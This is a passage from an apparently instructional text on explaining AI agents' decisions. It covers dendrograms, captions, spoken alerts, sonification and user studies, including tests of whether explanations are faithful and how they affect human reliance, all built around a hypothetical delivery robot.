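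### Similar embeddings, different actions

A dendrogram can't explain why an agent took a particular action, because two states that join low in the tree may still lead to different actions. In a hypothetical robot whose embedding has two numbers and whose stop logit is ten times the first, a small difference in that first number between two states becomes a difference ten times as large in the logit.

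| State | Embedding | Stop logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian at the kerb, dull day | (0.1, 0) | 1 |
| Pedestrian stepping off, dull day | (0.4, 0) | 4 |
| Pedestrian at the kerb, sunny day | (0.1, 5) | 1 |

The two dull-day states are 0.3 apart, while the sunny one is about 5 from each. Every linkage rule therefore joins the dull-day states first. If the logits for slow and go are 2 and 3 in all three states, the robot goes in the first and third and stops in the second. The top split in the tree separates the states by weather, which has no effect on the stop logit, while the difference that decides the action appears only at the lowest merge.

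The developer could instead cluster the states by their logits. The two states at the kerb would then join at a height of zero, and the tree would show which situations the robot treats alike when it acts. She could also keep the original tree and colour each leaf by the chosen action. A branch of mixed colours would show where small differences in the embedding go with different actions. She would still have to change the scene and run the policy again to find out which part of it determines the action in any one of those states.

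## Adding text and sound

People who look at a saliency map, a bounding box or a dendrogram usually turn it into a sentence, such as "the robot stopped for the cyclist". A developer can show that sentence on the display or have the robot speak it, and speech also reaches people who can't look at a screen. But a sentence can easily go beyond what the measurements support, and a fluent one may persuade people even when the agent is wrong.

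### What words can add

Adding the word "cyclist" to a bright patch makes clear that it refers to her, when it could otherwise refer to her jacket or the wall behind her. Words can also describe an absence. Where a display has no box, viewers can tell from the caption "no person detected with confidence above 0.5" that the detector may still have found someone with lower confidence.

A number beside a box can show uncertainty, but words can also name the alternatives, as in "a cyclist, or possibly someone pushing a pram". *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used sentences from chest X-ray reports that give a finding's location, size and severity, how certain it is, and which other diagnoses might explain it. Of these, a heat map can show only the location.

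Words can also refer to the past and the future. Sado and colleagues describe a robot that reports to its supervisor after exploring an area. It should be able to list the alternatives it considered, give reasons for its actions, and explain where events departed from its plan. The delivery robot might report that it is waiting for a cyclist who has gone behind a van. She is no longer visible, so no box or saliency map of the current frame can show her.

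Reasons are harder to supply. A reason can be a belief ("it stopped because it detected a cyclist") or a goal ("it stopped to let her pass"). Some agents store their beliefs and goals explicitly. According to Sado and colleagues, such an agent can keep a log of them, from which a program selects the ones behind an action. A neural policy like the delivery robot's keeps no such log, so any goal in its caption has to come from another source.

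### Filling a template

The simplest source of text is a fixed sentence with gaps. For the delivery robot, the software could work as follows:

1. The detector lists the objects in the frame.
2. The software measures how far blurring each object lowers the probability of the chosen action.
3. It drops any object whose effect is below a limit, such as 0.1.
4. It puts the remaining names and numbers into the sentence.

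In the illustrative frame used earlier, this produces "Stop. Blurring the pedestrian lowers the probability of stopping by 0.48, and blurring the cyclist lowers it by 0.29." The blanks can hold other measurements too. In another survey of explainable reinforcement learning, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) describe agents that use remembered episodes to compare actions, for instance giving one an 85 per cent chance of success and another 38 per cent. The sentences that Kaufman and Levy read from a dendrogram also follow a fixed template.

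A caption template can combine two correct measurements into a false sentence. The word "cyclist" comes from the detector, while the 0.29 comes from the policy. If the policy is responding to the cyclist's yellow jacket, "it stopped for the cyclist" is plausible but unfaithful. A developer can check by hanging the jacket on a post where the cyclist was. If the robot still stops, and nothing else caused it to, the caption is wrong about why it stopped.

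Templates also fail when the cause has no label. If the robot slows because of glare, software that always names the most influential labelled object would still name one, even if blurring that object changes the probability by only 0.02. The limit in step 3 prevents this if the template has a second sentence for such cases: "None of the labelled objects had much effect."

With a template, a developer can trace each word to a detection or a measurement. Milani and colleagues consider templates clearer than free text, though templates force every explanation into the same form.

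### Learning from human explanations

A network can also learn to write explanations from examples. People watch an agent and explain its actions, and the network learns to produce similar sentences. Training typically minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_t\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},x,a)$$

where $w_t$ is the $t$-th word a person wrote, $x$ is the image and $a$ is the action. The loss is low when the network predicts the human's words well. It contains nothing about how the policy chose $a$. If people always write "it stopped for the pedestrian" when a pedestrian is in view, the network will learn to write that too, even for a robot that stops because of a shop sign.

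Milani and colleagues warn that such explanations can increase people's trust in an agent without being based on how it decides. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, would call them justifications, meaning arguments that a decision is correct, which need not include any information about how the system reached it.

Kayser and colleagues trained a network that first predicts a finding, such as pneumonia, from an X-ray, then writes an explanation from that prediction and its embedding of the image. The explanation can't have influenced the prediction because it comes afterwards, although both use the same embedding. If the prediction is wrong, the network still writes an explanation for it.

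One test is to keep the frame fixed and change the action given to the text generator. Some change in the text is reasonable, because different actions need different reasons. But if the generator produces "a pedestrian is close" when the action is "stop" and "the path is clear" when the action is "go", it is adjusting its description of the scene to suit the action.

A further test is to remove the object that the text names, then run both the policy and the text generator again.

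| | The new text still names the object | The new text no longer names it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot still stops | The text is wrong about the scene and probably about the cause | The text follows the scene, but the robot didn't need this object in order to stop |
| The robot no longer stops | The object mattered, but the text doesn't follow the scene | The result fits the explanation |

In the top row, a second pedestrian may have stopped the robot, so the developer should remove both.

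A single frame proves little, so she should repeat the test on many frames and include a control. Let $F$ be the difference between two rates:

$$F=P(\text{action changes}\mid\text{named object removed})-P(\text{action changes}\mid\text{unnamed object removed})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the object named in the text changes the agent's action in 40 of 100 frames, and removing an unnamed object of similar size changes it in 35. Then $F$, the difference between the two rates, is only 0.05, and the text is barely better than naming objects at random. If another text generator named the right objects in 40 frames and irrelevant ones in the other 60, removing the named objects would also change the action in 40 frames, but removing the unnamed ones would probably change it in fewer than 35.

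### The agent's own stated reasoning

Some agents write out their reasoning before they act. The model receives this text as input when it produces the next step, so the text can influence the action, but whether it does has to be tested. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues described earlier, inserting mistakes into the written reasoning lowered accuracy far more than using wrong image crops did, so the text mattered. In a driving model, human evaluators found that better reasoning did not consistently go with better paths. Both results are only indirect evidence about a robot that explains why it stopped.

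Suppose the delivery robot draws a box to mark the cyclist and writes, "The cyclist is moving towards me, so I should stop." The box might be on the cone instead, the cyclist might be moving away, or the robot might have stopped regardless of what it wrote. The developer can test the link from text to action by changing the sentence to "The cyclist is moving away, so I can go" and letting the robot continue with the same frame. If it still stops, the sentence did not determine the action.

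She can test whether the text reflects the scene by removing the cyclist from the simulator and having the robot write its reasoning again. A robot might pass the first test and fail this one if its actions follow its text while the text still describes the missing cyclist.

Neither test shows what the text leaves out. To check for this, the developer can add something that changes the action and see whether the text mentions it. If a red sticker on a shop window makes the robot stop, but the robot writes that it stopped because a pedestrian was near, the text omits the cause. A pedestrian may in fact be near, so a viewer who compares the text with the scene would find nothing wrong.

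### Two captions for one frame

Here is a caption for the delivery robot that claims only what the display supports:

> The agent's action is to stop, with a probability of 0.67. Blurring the pedestrian lowers this probability to 0.19, and blurring the cyclist lowers it to 0.37. Blurring the cone or the shop sign has no effect. A separate detector supplied the labels and gave the cyclist a confidence of 0.48.

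This one overclaims:

> I stopped because I saw a pedestrian about to cross and wanted to keep her safe. I ignored the shop sign.

The measurements show that the part of the image containing the pedestrian affects the probability of stopping, but not that the policy recognised her as a pedestrian, predicted that she would cross or had the goal of keeping her safe. The overclaiming caption also leaves out the cyclist, although blurring only the cyclist would make the robot slow down instead of stopping. Even "I ignored the shop sign" is false, because blurring the sign changes the logits, though not the probabilities.

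The accurate caption would be of little use to a pedestrian with two seconds to read it. Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish faithfulness from explicitness, which is how readily the intended user can understand an explanation. A short sign on the robot could read "Stopping. Pedestrian and cyclist ahead." People will probably assume that the second sentence explains the first. The blurring test supports that assumption in this frame, but a developer would have to check it in many others before settling on the wording.

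### Combining maps, boxes and text

A visual question answering system gives a short answer to a question about an image. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict when such a system will be wrong.

Their system chose among 3,000 possible answers and used an attention map over a 14 by 14 grid. The researchers built most of the other explanations from this map and from a dataset in which people outlined objects and described them. They averaged the attention inside each outlined box and displayed the five boxes with the highest averages. They used the same attention weights to select part of a scene graph, a diagram of how objects relate to each other (for example, "man riding horse"). For the text, they chose human-written descriptions of the regions that overlapped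 most with the attention map.

People, not the network, supplied the names and descriptions, so a caption could mention a horse that the network had failed to recognise. Another display, object attention, outlined whole objects but used a different image encoder from the one that produced the answers.

The 90 participants formed six groups of 15.

| Group | Explanations | Trials | Trials per person |
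| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | None | 4,124 | 275 |
| Spatial attention | Attention map | 1,826 | 122 |
| Active attention | Attention map that participants could redraw | 1,021 | 68 |
| Semantic | Boxes, scene graph and text | 1,261 | 84 |
| Object attention | Attention map of whole objects | 1,435 | 96 |
| All | Every explanation | 846 | 56 |

In each trial, participants saw an image and a question, predicted whether the system would answer correctly and rated their confidence. They then saw the correct answer and the system's top five answers with their probabilities. The researchers left out yes-or-no and counting questions. The explanation groups alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and five without. Before predicting, they rated how helpful each explanation was. Every participant had up to an hour.

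All the explanation groups predicted more accurately than the control group. The improvement was significant when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). Warning people of mistakes is probably more valuable than confirming correct results. However, each person contributed dozens of trials, and trials from the same person tend to be alike. If the chi-squared test treated them as independent, these p-values are too small.

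Seeing every explanation brought no further gain. In interviews, participants said this might be because there was too much information or because some of the explanations conflicted. The group that saw every explanation also completed only about a fifth as many trials per person as the control group, partly because rating the explanations took extra time.

Participants' ratings did not reliably show whether the explanations helped them. People who rated the explanations as more helpful predicted better when the system was right but worse when it was wrong. The group that could redraw the attention map was more confident than the other explanation groups but less accurate on average.

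The study can't show what the text contributed, because no group received text alone. The semantic group might have done just as well with only the boxes.

### Text and saliency maps for chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues tested written explanations separately from saliency maps. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions. For each X-ray, an AI model suggested one finding, and the participant received either no explanation, a Grad-CAM saliency map, a written explanation or both. The participant then marked the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

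The researchers chose the X-rays so that the model was right 70 per cent of the time. Three radiologists rated the factual correctness of each explanation on a scale from 1 to 7. Factual correctness differs from faithfulness, because an explanation can describe the X-ray correctly and still misrepresent how the network reached its prediction.

Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong advice. When the model was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 points less accurate than those with both text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with a map alone. If the text was also factually good, they were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the wrong advice than participants with no explanation.

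The same readiness to agree helped when the model was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, text alone beat maps by 6.6 points and the combination by 5.7. Overall, participants agreed with the model 67.3 per cent of the time when they saw text alone, and 63.8 per cent on average in the other conditions. Text seems to have made people more likely to agree with the model, but no better at recognising when it was right.

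Combining text with a saliency map worked best when right answers came with good explanations and wrong answers with poor ones. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher with the combination than with no explanation, and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. When the quality of the explanation did not match the quality of the advice, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. The combination lowered it by 3.9 points, a difference that was just short of significant (p = 0.06).

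Adding a map therefore doesn't guarantee that text won't mislead. A true caption can also make a bad decision look reasonable. If the delivery robot correctly reports "pedestrian on the left, cyclist behind her" and then drives on, the caption may persuade an operator that the robot has taken both people into account.

Participants preferred text by a clear margin.

| Condition | Average rank (1 is best) | Seconds per X-ray |
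| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 39.6 |
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Text and saliency map | 2.05 | 43.1 |

They also thought that the model with saliency maps was on average 17 per cent less accurate than the model with text, although all four models were equally accurate. The experiment took place online, and the text imitated radiology reports, which can sound authoritative. More tentative wording might cause less over-reliance, but the study didn't vary the wording separately.

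### Spoken explanations in cars

Reading a caption takes a driver's eyes off the road, so several experiments have used speech. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a driving simulator with automatic emergency braking. The students steered the car themselves along a 12-kilometre course with hazards such as debris and jaywalkers. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers call a "how" message. Another heard the "why" message "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a control group heard no message. All four groups heard a braking sound.

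The students ran over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times with the "how" message alone ("Car is braking"), compared with 1.06 times with the combined message. "Obstacle ahead" on its own made no difference compared with silence. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering.

That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't measure who the drivers thought was in charge. The messages also had a significant effect on only one of six measures of driving, the road edge. The other five included collisions and speeding.

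Drivers who heard a reason rated the car more highly on an index of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed. Koo and colleagues also report that the combined message made drivers feel worse. This finding is doubtful because the paper's averages show the opposite if the scores run in the direction it describes.

*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) varied when a simulated car that did all the driving explained its actions. Each of the 32 participants took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. In one drive, the car gave no explanations. In another, it spoke 7 seconds before acting: "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." In a third, it spoke within a second after acting: "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." In the fourth, it asked for permission: "Unclear lane lines, reroute?"

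Participants gave significantly higher trust ratings when the car explained itself before acting than in each of the other three drives. When the ratings for explanations before and after the action were averaged, they were no higher than those for the silent drive. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives. Asking for permission didn't raise trust ratings above those for the silent drive, and participants considered that car less intelligent than the one that explained itself in advance.

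Each condition had its own set of events, which could account for some of the difference in trust. The car that spoke in advance met heavy traffic and an oversized vehicle, while the car that asked permission met unclear lane markings. The explanations were also always correct, so the study doesn't show whether listeners would have noticed a false one.

**Wrong explanations.** *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) found that confidence in an automated car's driving was lower when its explanations contained errors, even though the driving stayed the same. Average confidence was 5.16 with accurate explanations, 3.68 with a low level of error and 2.84 with a high level. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), which uses the same error levels and kinds of rating, found that a situation's difficulty and potential harm affected confidence more when the explanations had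 a low level of error than when they were accurate.

Whether this loss of confidence is sensible depends on how the car produces its descriptions. If the same network describes the road and drives, a false description is good evidence of a driving fault, but if a separate detector fills in a template, the description can be wrong while the driving is sound. Passengers usually can't tell which system their car uses.

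### Timing, noise and interruption

At 150 words a minute, the spoken message "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds, so if it starts one second before the braking, it is still playing when the car slows. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second covers 14 metres in those 2.8 seconds. In the Tempe crash, the alert came too late for even one word to be spoken.

An alert tone can be much shorter than speech. It needs no translation, but listeners have to learn what it means, and it can't indicate which object it refers to. One practical option is to signal urgency with a tone and then give the reason in speech, such as a short beep as the robot brakes, followed by "Cyclist ahead".

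False alarms matter more for tones than for boxes, because a sound is harder to shut out than an image. As an invented example, suppose a robot checks its path 1,000 times and someone is in the way 10 times. If its alert sounds on 9 of those occasions and on 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50, only 9 of the 59 alerts (about 15 per cent) are justified. People who hear the alert every day may stop reacting to it. The same problem arises whenever real hazards are rare.

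Street noise can mask a sound, especially if the two contain similar frequencies. A lorry's engine would mask a low hum from the robot, while a higher tone might still be audible. Making the robot louder as the street gets louder would help, but it would also annoy more people. A light that flashes with the tone can alert people who can't hear it.

Masking is particularly dangerous in messages that use negation. If a passing motorcycle drowns out the first word of "Not safe to cross", a pedestrian hears "safe to cross". "Wait" is a better message because a pedestrian who misses it hears no instruction instead of the opposite one.

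Interruption causes a similar problem. If the robot begins "Clear to cross after the cyclist passes" and a more urgent message cuts it off after three words, the listener hears only "Clear to cross", which is false. The robot should therefore state the condition first or say nothing until the path is clear.

Software also needs a rule for messages that overlap. It could let a warning interrupt an explanation, but not the reverse, and delete waiting messages once they are out of date. Announcing every new label would not work, because labels can change faster than a voice can read them out, as they did in Tempe.

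Blind users need sound or touch for everything other people get from the display. Screen readers and braille displays can use a caption stored as text, but not one drawn into the image. Directions have to be explicit, so "cyclist on your left" is more useful than "cyclist here". Blind pedestrians listen to traffic to judge when to cross, and a robot that talks or hums continuously could mask the sounds they rely on. Short messages, with more detail on request, would interfere less.

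### Turning data into sound

Sonification means turning data into sound without using words. A Geiger counter does this by clicking faster as radiation increases. For the delivery robot, pitch could represent the probability $p$ of stopping:

$$f=220\times 2^{2p}\ \text{Hz}$$

The tone rises by two octaves, from 220 Hz at $p=0$ to 880 Hz at $p=1$. The formula uses a power of 2 because people hear equal ratios of frequency as roughly equal steps. The tone is 557 Hz at the robot's probability of 0.67. The software could also play the sound further to the left or right to show where an influential object is.

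Sonification can mislead in the same ways as a heat map. Rescaling the sound for each frame would exaggerate weak effects, as rescaling colours does. If the software plays a separate tone for every object, listeners may be unable to tell the tones apart. A listener who hears only the agent's probability of stopping doesn't learn what caused it.

In *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Schuller, Virtanen and colleagues argue that sound could explain AI systems to drivers, surgeons and visually impaired people, because it can attract attention and doesn't require looking at a screen. They also claim that people can take in large amounts of information better by ear than by eye. Their position paper has no user data, so these remain proposals. They acknowledge that they had no benchmark for comparing sonified explanations with visual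 ones.

Most of the related work explains networks that classify sounds. *AudioMNIST* (2018) uses layer-wise relevance propagation on networks that recognise spoken digits and turns the results into "audible heatmaps". In its user study, these were easier to interpret than visual heat maps. *Explainable Acoustic Scene Classification* (Bicer, Götz and colleagues, 2022) uses Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation to build filters that keep the parts of a recording that contributed to the network's decision. Since guided backpropagation failed the weight test on image classifiers, a developer should repeat that test before trusting what she hears.

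*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) notes that even for audio networks, many explanations are still visual or numerical. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026), studies of audio networks mostly judge saliency maps by eye and lack quantitative tests of whether the maps match what the network uses.

These results don't transfer easily to an agent with a camera. An audio classifier's input is already a sound, so software can play the important part of it. A picture of a pavement has no sound to play, so someone has to invent a way to represent it in sound, which listeners must then learn.

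*Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021) suggests what that code might need to include. In its experiment on recognising emotions in voices, participants benefited from descriptions of vocal cues and from counterfactual explanations, which show how the input would have to differ to produce another answer, but not from saliency. For the delivery robot, a simple comparison would be to play the tone for the real frame, then the tone for the same frame with the pedestrian blurred. The pitch would drop from 557 to 286 Hz, almost an octave, while blurring the cone would leave it unchanged.

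## Testing the display on the people who will use it

A display can match the network perfectly and still not help the person looking at it. People's opinions are a poor guide. The doctors who judged chest X-rays preferred text, although text alone made them more likely to accept wrong advice. Automatic measures can't settle the question either. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps for images and notes that automatic scores for faithfulness typically give different results from tests with people. To find out whether a saliency map helps the delivery robot's operators, the developer has to give them a task and see how well they do it.

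### A task with a right answer

A researcher can randomly assign the operators to two groups and show both the same clips of the robot, but show the saliency map to only one group. Both groups then do a task that she can score.

| Task | Source of the right answer | What could spoil the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the robot's next action | What the robot did next | The street scene may make the action obvious |
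| Choose the better of two robots | Their results over many runs | A clip may show the better robot's only mistake |
| Find the robot with a fault | The developer, who planted the fault | A planted fault may be easier to see than a natural one |

Guessing should score badly on the test. If the robot goes in 80 per cent of the clips, an operator who always answers "go" scores 80 per cent without understanding the display. With equal numbers of stop, slow and go clips, guessing scores 33 per cent. The number of possible actions also affects what a score means. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares a task with 4 possible actions and one with 144. A score of 30 per cent is barely better than guessing in the first task but far better in the second, where guessing would score only 0.7 per cent.

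A test of a saliency map should compare people who see the map with people who see the same video without it. Müller describes a study in which participants chose among four predictions with names like "class 1" and "class 2". They could tell the options apart only by the saliency maps, and the researchers compared their results with random guessing. Doing better than chance in such a test shows that the maps contain some information, but not that they add anything to an ordinary picture with ordinary labels.

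The clips also have to include some of the robot's mistakes. If the robot makes one mistake in every 100 clips, a set of 50 may contain none, and operators who accept every action will look well informed. The developer could choose clips so that the robot is wrong in a third of them, then report the results for right and wrong actions separately.

She will probably need more people than she expects. If each operator answers one question, she needs about 390 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent correct. Asking each person many questions reduces that number, but not in proportion to the number of questions, because one person's answers tend to be alike. With groups of about 30, she could easily miss a useful effect.

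Trust needs to be measured separately. If operators with the map rate their trust in the robot at 6 out of 7 and operators without it rate theirs at 5, the map has raised trust, but the robot may not deserve it. The developer can learn more by showing both groups a good robot and a bad one. A helpful display should raise trust in the good robot and lower it in the bad one.

### Accepting right choices and rejecting wrong ones

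Suppose operators can accept or override each of the robot's choices. In an invented example, a heat map raises their acceptance from 80 to 90 per cent when the robot is right, and from 40 to 60 per cent when it is wrong. An operator relies on the robot correctly by accepting a right choice or overriding a wrong one. If the robot is right with probability $p$, and operators accept right choices at rate $a_r$ and wrong ones at rate $a_w$, the rate of correct reliance is

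$$R=p\,a_r+(1-p)(1-a_w)$$

For a robot that is right 70 per cent of the time, this gives $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.6=0.74$ without the map and $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.4=0.75$ with it.

| How often the robot is right | Correct reliance without the map | Correct reliance with the map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70% | 65% |
| 70% | 74% | 75% |
| 95% | 79% | 87.5% |

If $p$ is the fraction of the robot's choices that are right, the map adds $0.1p$ to correct reliance through those choices and subtracts $0.2(1-p)$ through the wrong ones. It therefore raises the total only if the robot is right more than two thirds of the time. A developer would judge the map a success after testing it on a reliable robot and a failure after testing it on an unreliable one, even though the operators behaved the same way in both tests.

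The map has not made operators better at telling right choices from wrong ones either. Without it, they accept right choices 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and with it, 30 points more often. They have become more willing to agree. When the robot is right 95 per cent of the time, operators who accepted everything would score 95 per cent, better than either group in the table. The developer should therefore publish the acceptance rates for right and wrong choices as well as the total score.

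The total also gives every error the same weight. Suppose accepting a wrong choice, such as driving on towards a pedestrian, is ten times as serious as overriding a right one. With a robot that is right 70 per cent of the time, operators without the map override 14 right choices in every 100 and accept 12 wrong ones, for a weighted error score of $14+120=134$. With the map they override 7 and accept 18, for a score of $7+180=187$. The map therefore raises correct reliance by one point but increases the weighted error score by 40 per cent.

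Müller lists several studies in which saliency maps made people agree with an AI more often without making their own answers more accurate. In one, medical experts who saw the maps found disease in normal images. In another, the maps made people more likely to agree with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less likely to agree with its high-confidence ones.

### Choosing between agents

Greydanus and colleagues used their Breakout agents to test whether people can spot a planted fault. One agent had trained with hint pixels that encoded an expert's move, and the other had trained with random pixels in the same place. Thirty-one students watched videos of both agents and said which had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

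| Agent judged more robust | Students, video only | Students, video with saliency maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent trained with hints | 15 | 8 |
| Agent trained with random pixels | 11 | 18 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

The right answer is the agent trained with random pixels, which had to learn from the game itself. When asked what the other agent mainly used to make decisions, 21 students said the ball after watching the plain video, while 21 said the hint pixels with the saliency maps.

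Every student saw the maps second, so part of the change could come from watching the videos twice or hearing the question again. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how large that part was. It was probably small, because the agents played almost identically and students wrote that they had changed their minds after seeing the agent's attention to "the green dots". But this fault is unusually easy to show with a saliency map, since the agent depended on a spot where nothing happens in the game. Even so, 13 of the 31 students didn't pick the sounder agent after seeing the maps.

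Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, ran a larger test with separate groups. They trained three Ms Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the game's normal rewards, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. Participants couldn't watch thousands of steps of play, so they watched strategy summaries, short videos made from selected clips of an agent's behaviour.

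Half of the participants saw clips from randomly chosen moments. The others saw clips chosen by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which looks for varied moments when the choice of action matters. It scores the importance of a state $s$ by the gap between the agent's two highest Q-values:

$$I(s)=Q(s,a_{\text{best}})-Q(s,a_{\text{second}})$$

The original version used the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. With the delivery robot's illustrative Q-values of 4 for stop, 2 for slow and −5 for go, that gap is 9, and the new one is 2. The researchers changed the formula because Ms Pac-Man has nine actions, some of which the agents rarely used. The Q-value of a rarely used action can be arbitrarily low, which could make the original gap misleadingly large.

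Each summary contained five moments, with ten steps of play before and after each. Half of the participants in each group also saw a green saliency map, made with a selective version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers hid the game's score so that participants couldn't use it to judge the agents.

The 133 participants, recruited online, described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer. These choices measure trust in a way that can be marked right or wrong, unlike a rating.

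| Clips | Saliency map | Participants | Better agent chosen | Average score for picking objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | No | 33 | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 34 | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important | No | 33 | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important | Yes | 33 | 71% | 2.55 |

The choice of clips made more difference than the saliency maps. Without maps, participants who saw clips of important moments did significantly better on both tasks than those who saw random clips. Participants who saw random clips without maps scored 54 per cent at choosing the better agent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding maps to the random clips raised this to 65 per cent, just short of significance (p = 0.062). Adding maps to the important clips raised the score by only about one point.

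The saliency maps may have made participants worse at picking objects. With random clips, participants who also saw the maps scored half as high on this task as those who saw only the clips. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965. A test for harm would have given roughly 0.04, but the researchers hadn't planned one and it would be one of many, so the result is a reason to repeat the experiment, not enough to conclude that the maps did harm. With important clips, by contrast, participants who also saw maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088), mostly because they noticed that the agents relied on the area around Ms Pac-Man.

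Most participants seem to have made little use of the maps. They mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than one in three of their justifications for answers about an agent's strategy, and some commented that it was hard to see in a moving video. More seriously, some people in pilot studies thought an agent was good when its saliency was spread widely, because it seemed to be considering more information. In fact, these agents had not yet learned which information was important. A line of instructions could correct that misreading, and the developer should look for others like it before running a full experiment.

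### Predicting the next action

People can often predict what an agent will do as well from a plain picture as from a saliency map. Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps for Ms Pac-Man with human participants. When participants had to match maps to game scenes, they scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when participants had to predict the agent's behaviour, those who saw object saliency maps did no better than those who saw ordinary screenshots.

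People can predict a lot of an agent's behaviour from a screenshot by asking what they would do themselves. If Ms Pac-Man is next to a row of dots with no ghost nearby, most people will expect her to eat the dots. A saliency map adds little unless the agent plays in a way people wouldn't expect. Iyer and colleagues found large differences between trials and suggest identifying situations that people can't easily predict from screenshots, then testing the maps on those. For the delivery robot, a clip in which it stops on an empty pavement because of glare would be a better test than one in which a pedestrian is directly in its path, because almost everyone would predict that it stops for the pedestrian.

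If the developer uses only surprising clips, she won't learn how much the map helps with ordinary ones. She should choose the clips before she sees anyone's answers.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* compares saliency maps with reward bars, a bar chart that splits the reward an agent expects from each action into its sources. Reward bars for the delivery robot might show that it expects "go" to earn 3 for progress towards the customer and −8 for the risk of a collision. The saliency maps were made by altering objects such as tanks and forts, as described earlier.

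Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed 124 participants saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Participants predicted which of four actions the agent would take, and the researchers also scored their understanding of how the agent worked. Saliency maps gave no clear advantage in predicting actions. On understanding, participants who saw both displays scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers looked at each display separately, people who saw reward bars scored significantly higher than those who didn't, but the advantage for people who saw saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

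The reward bars may have helped more because they show directly whether an object makes an action more or less attractive to the agent. A saliency map of the delivery robot's camera image might highlight the cyclist, but a viewer still has to work out how she affects the choice to drive on. However, reward bars require an agent that predicts each part of its reward separately, which the robot's policy may not do.

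### What people think a robot perceives

People who share a pavement with a robot have to guess what it can sense. Someone standing behind it may assume that it can't detect her, even if its sensors cover every direction. In *Immersive Explainability*, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with 24 people who watched a simulated robot in virtual reality. The robot had no camera and used lidar to measure distances in all directions as it drove around obstacles to a goal.

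The researchers tested two displays. One drew the lidar rays, which changed from green to red where they hit an object. The other drew a white outline around each object, thicker for objects with more influence on the robot's forward speed. They measured this influence with a plain gradient and rescaled the scores at each moment. They ignored the gradient's sign, so an object that made the robot speed up looked the same as one that made it slow down.

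Each participant did 12 trials with no display, 12 with the rays, 12 with the outlines and 12 with both. There are 24 possible orders for these four blocks, and each of the 24 participants had a different one, so practice could not favour any display. In each trial, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped. The display stayed on for one more second, and then the participant ranked five objects by their importance to the robot.

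The researchers scored the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. If a participant puts $C$ pairs of objects in the right order and $D$ pairs in the wrong order, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Average scores were 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without them, a significant difference (p < 0.001). Five objects make ten pairs, so, ignoring ties, people ordered about 7.6 pairs correctly with the outlines and 7.1 without. They did fairly well even without the outlines, probably by assuming that objects close to the robot or in front of it mattered most.

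An improvement of half a pair is small, given that the outlines showed people the answer. The researchers used the same gradient scores to set the thickness of the outlines and to determine the correct ranking. The experiment therefore tested how well people could read and remember the outlines, but not whether the outlines were faithful to the policy. In a stronger test, researchers would ask people to predict what the robot would do without a certain object, then remove that object and run the robot again.

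The lidar rays had no significant effect on the rankings, but people felt they understood the robot better with them. On a seven-point scale covering whether they could perceive, understand and predict its behaviour, participants gave average ratings of 4.6 with no display, 5.5 with either the rays or the outlines alone, and 5.6 with both. A developer relying on these ratings alone would have judged the rays as useful as the outlines for this task.

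The rays could still be useful, because they show what the robot can sense, while the ranking task was about what affected its speed. A question such as "Can the robot detect the chair behind it?" would have tested the rays more fairly. The displays made no significant difference to participants' trust ratings.

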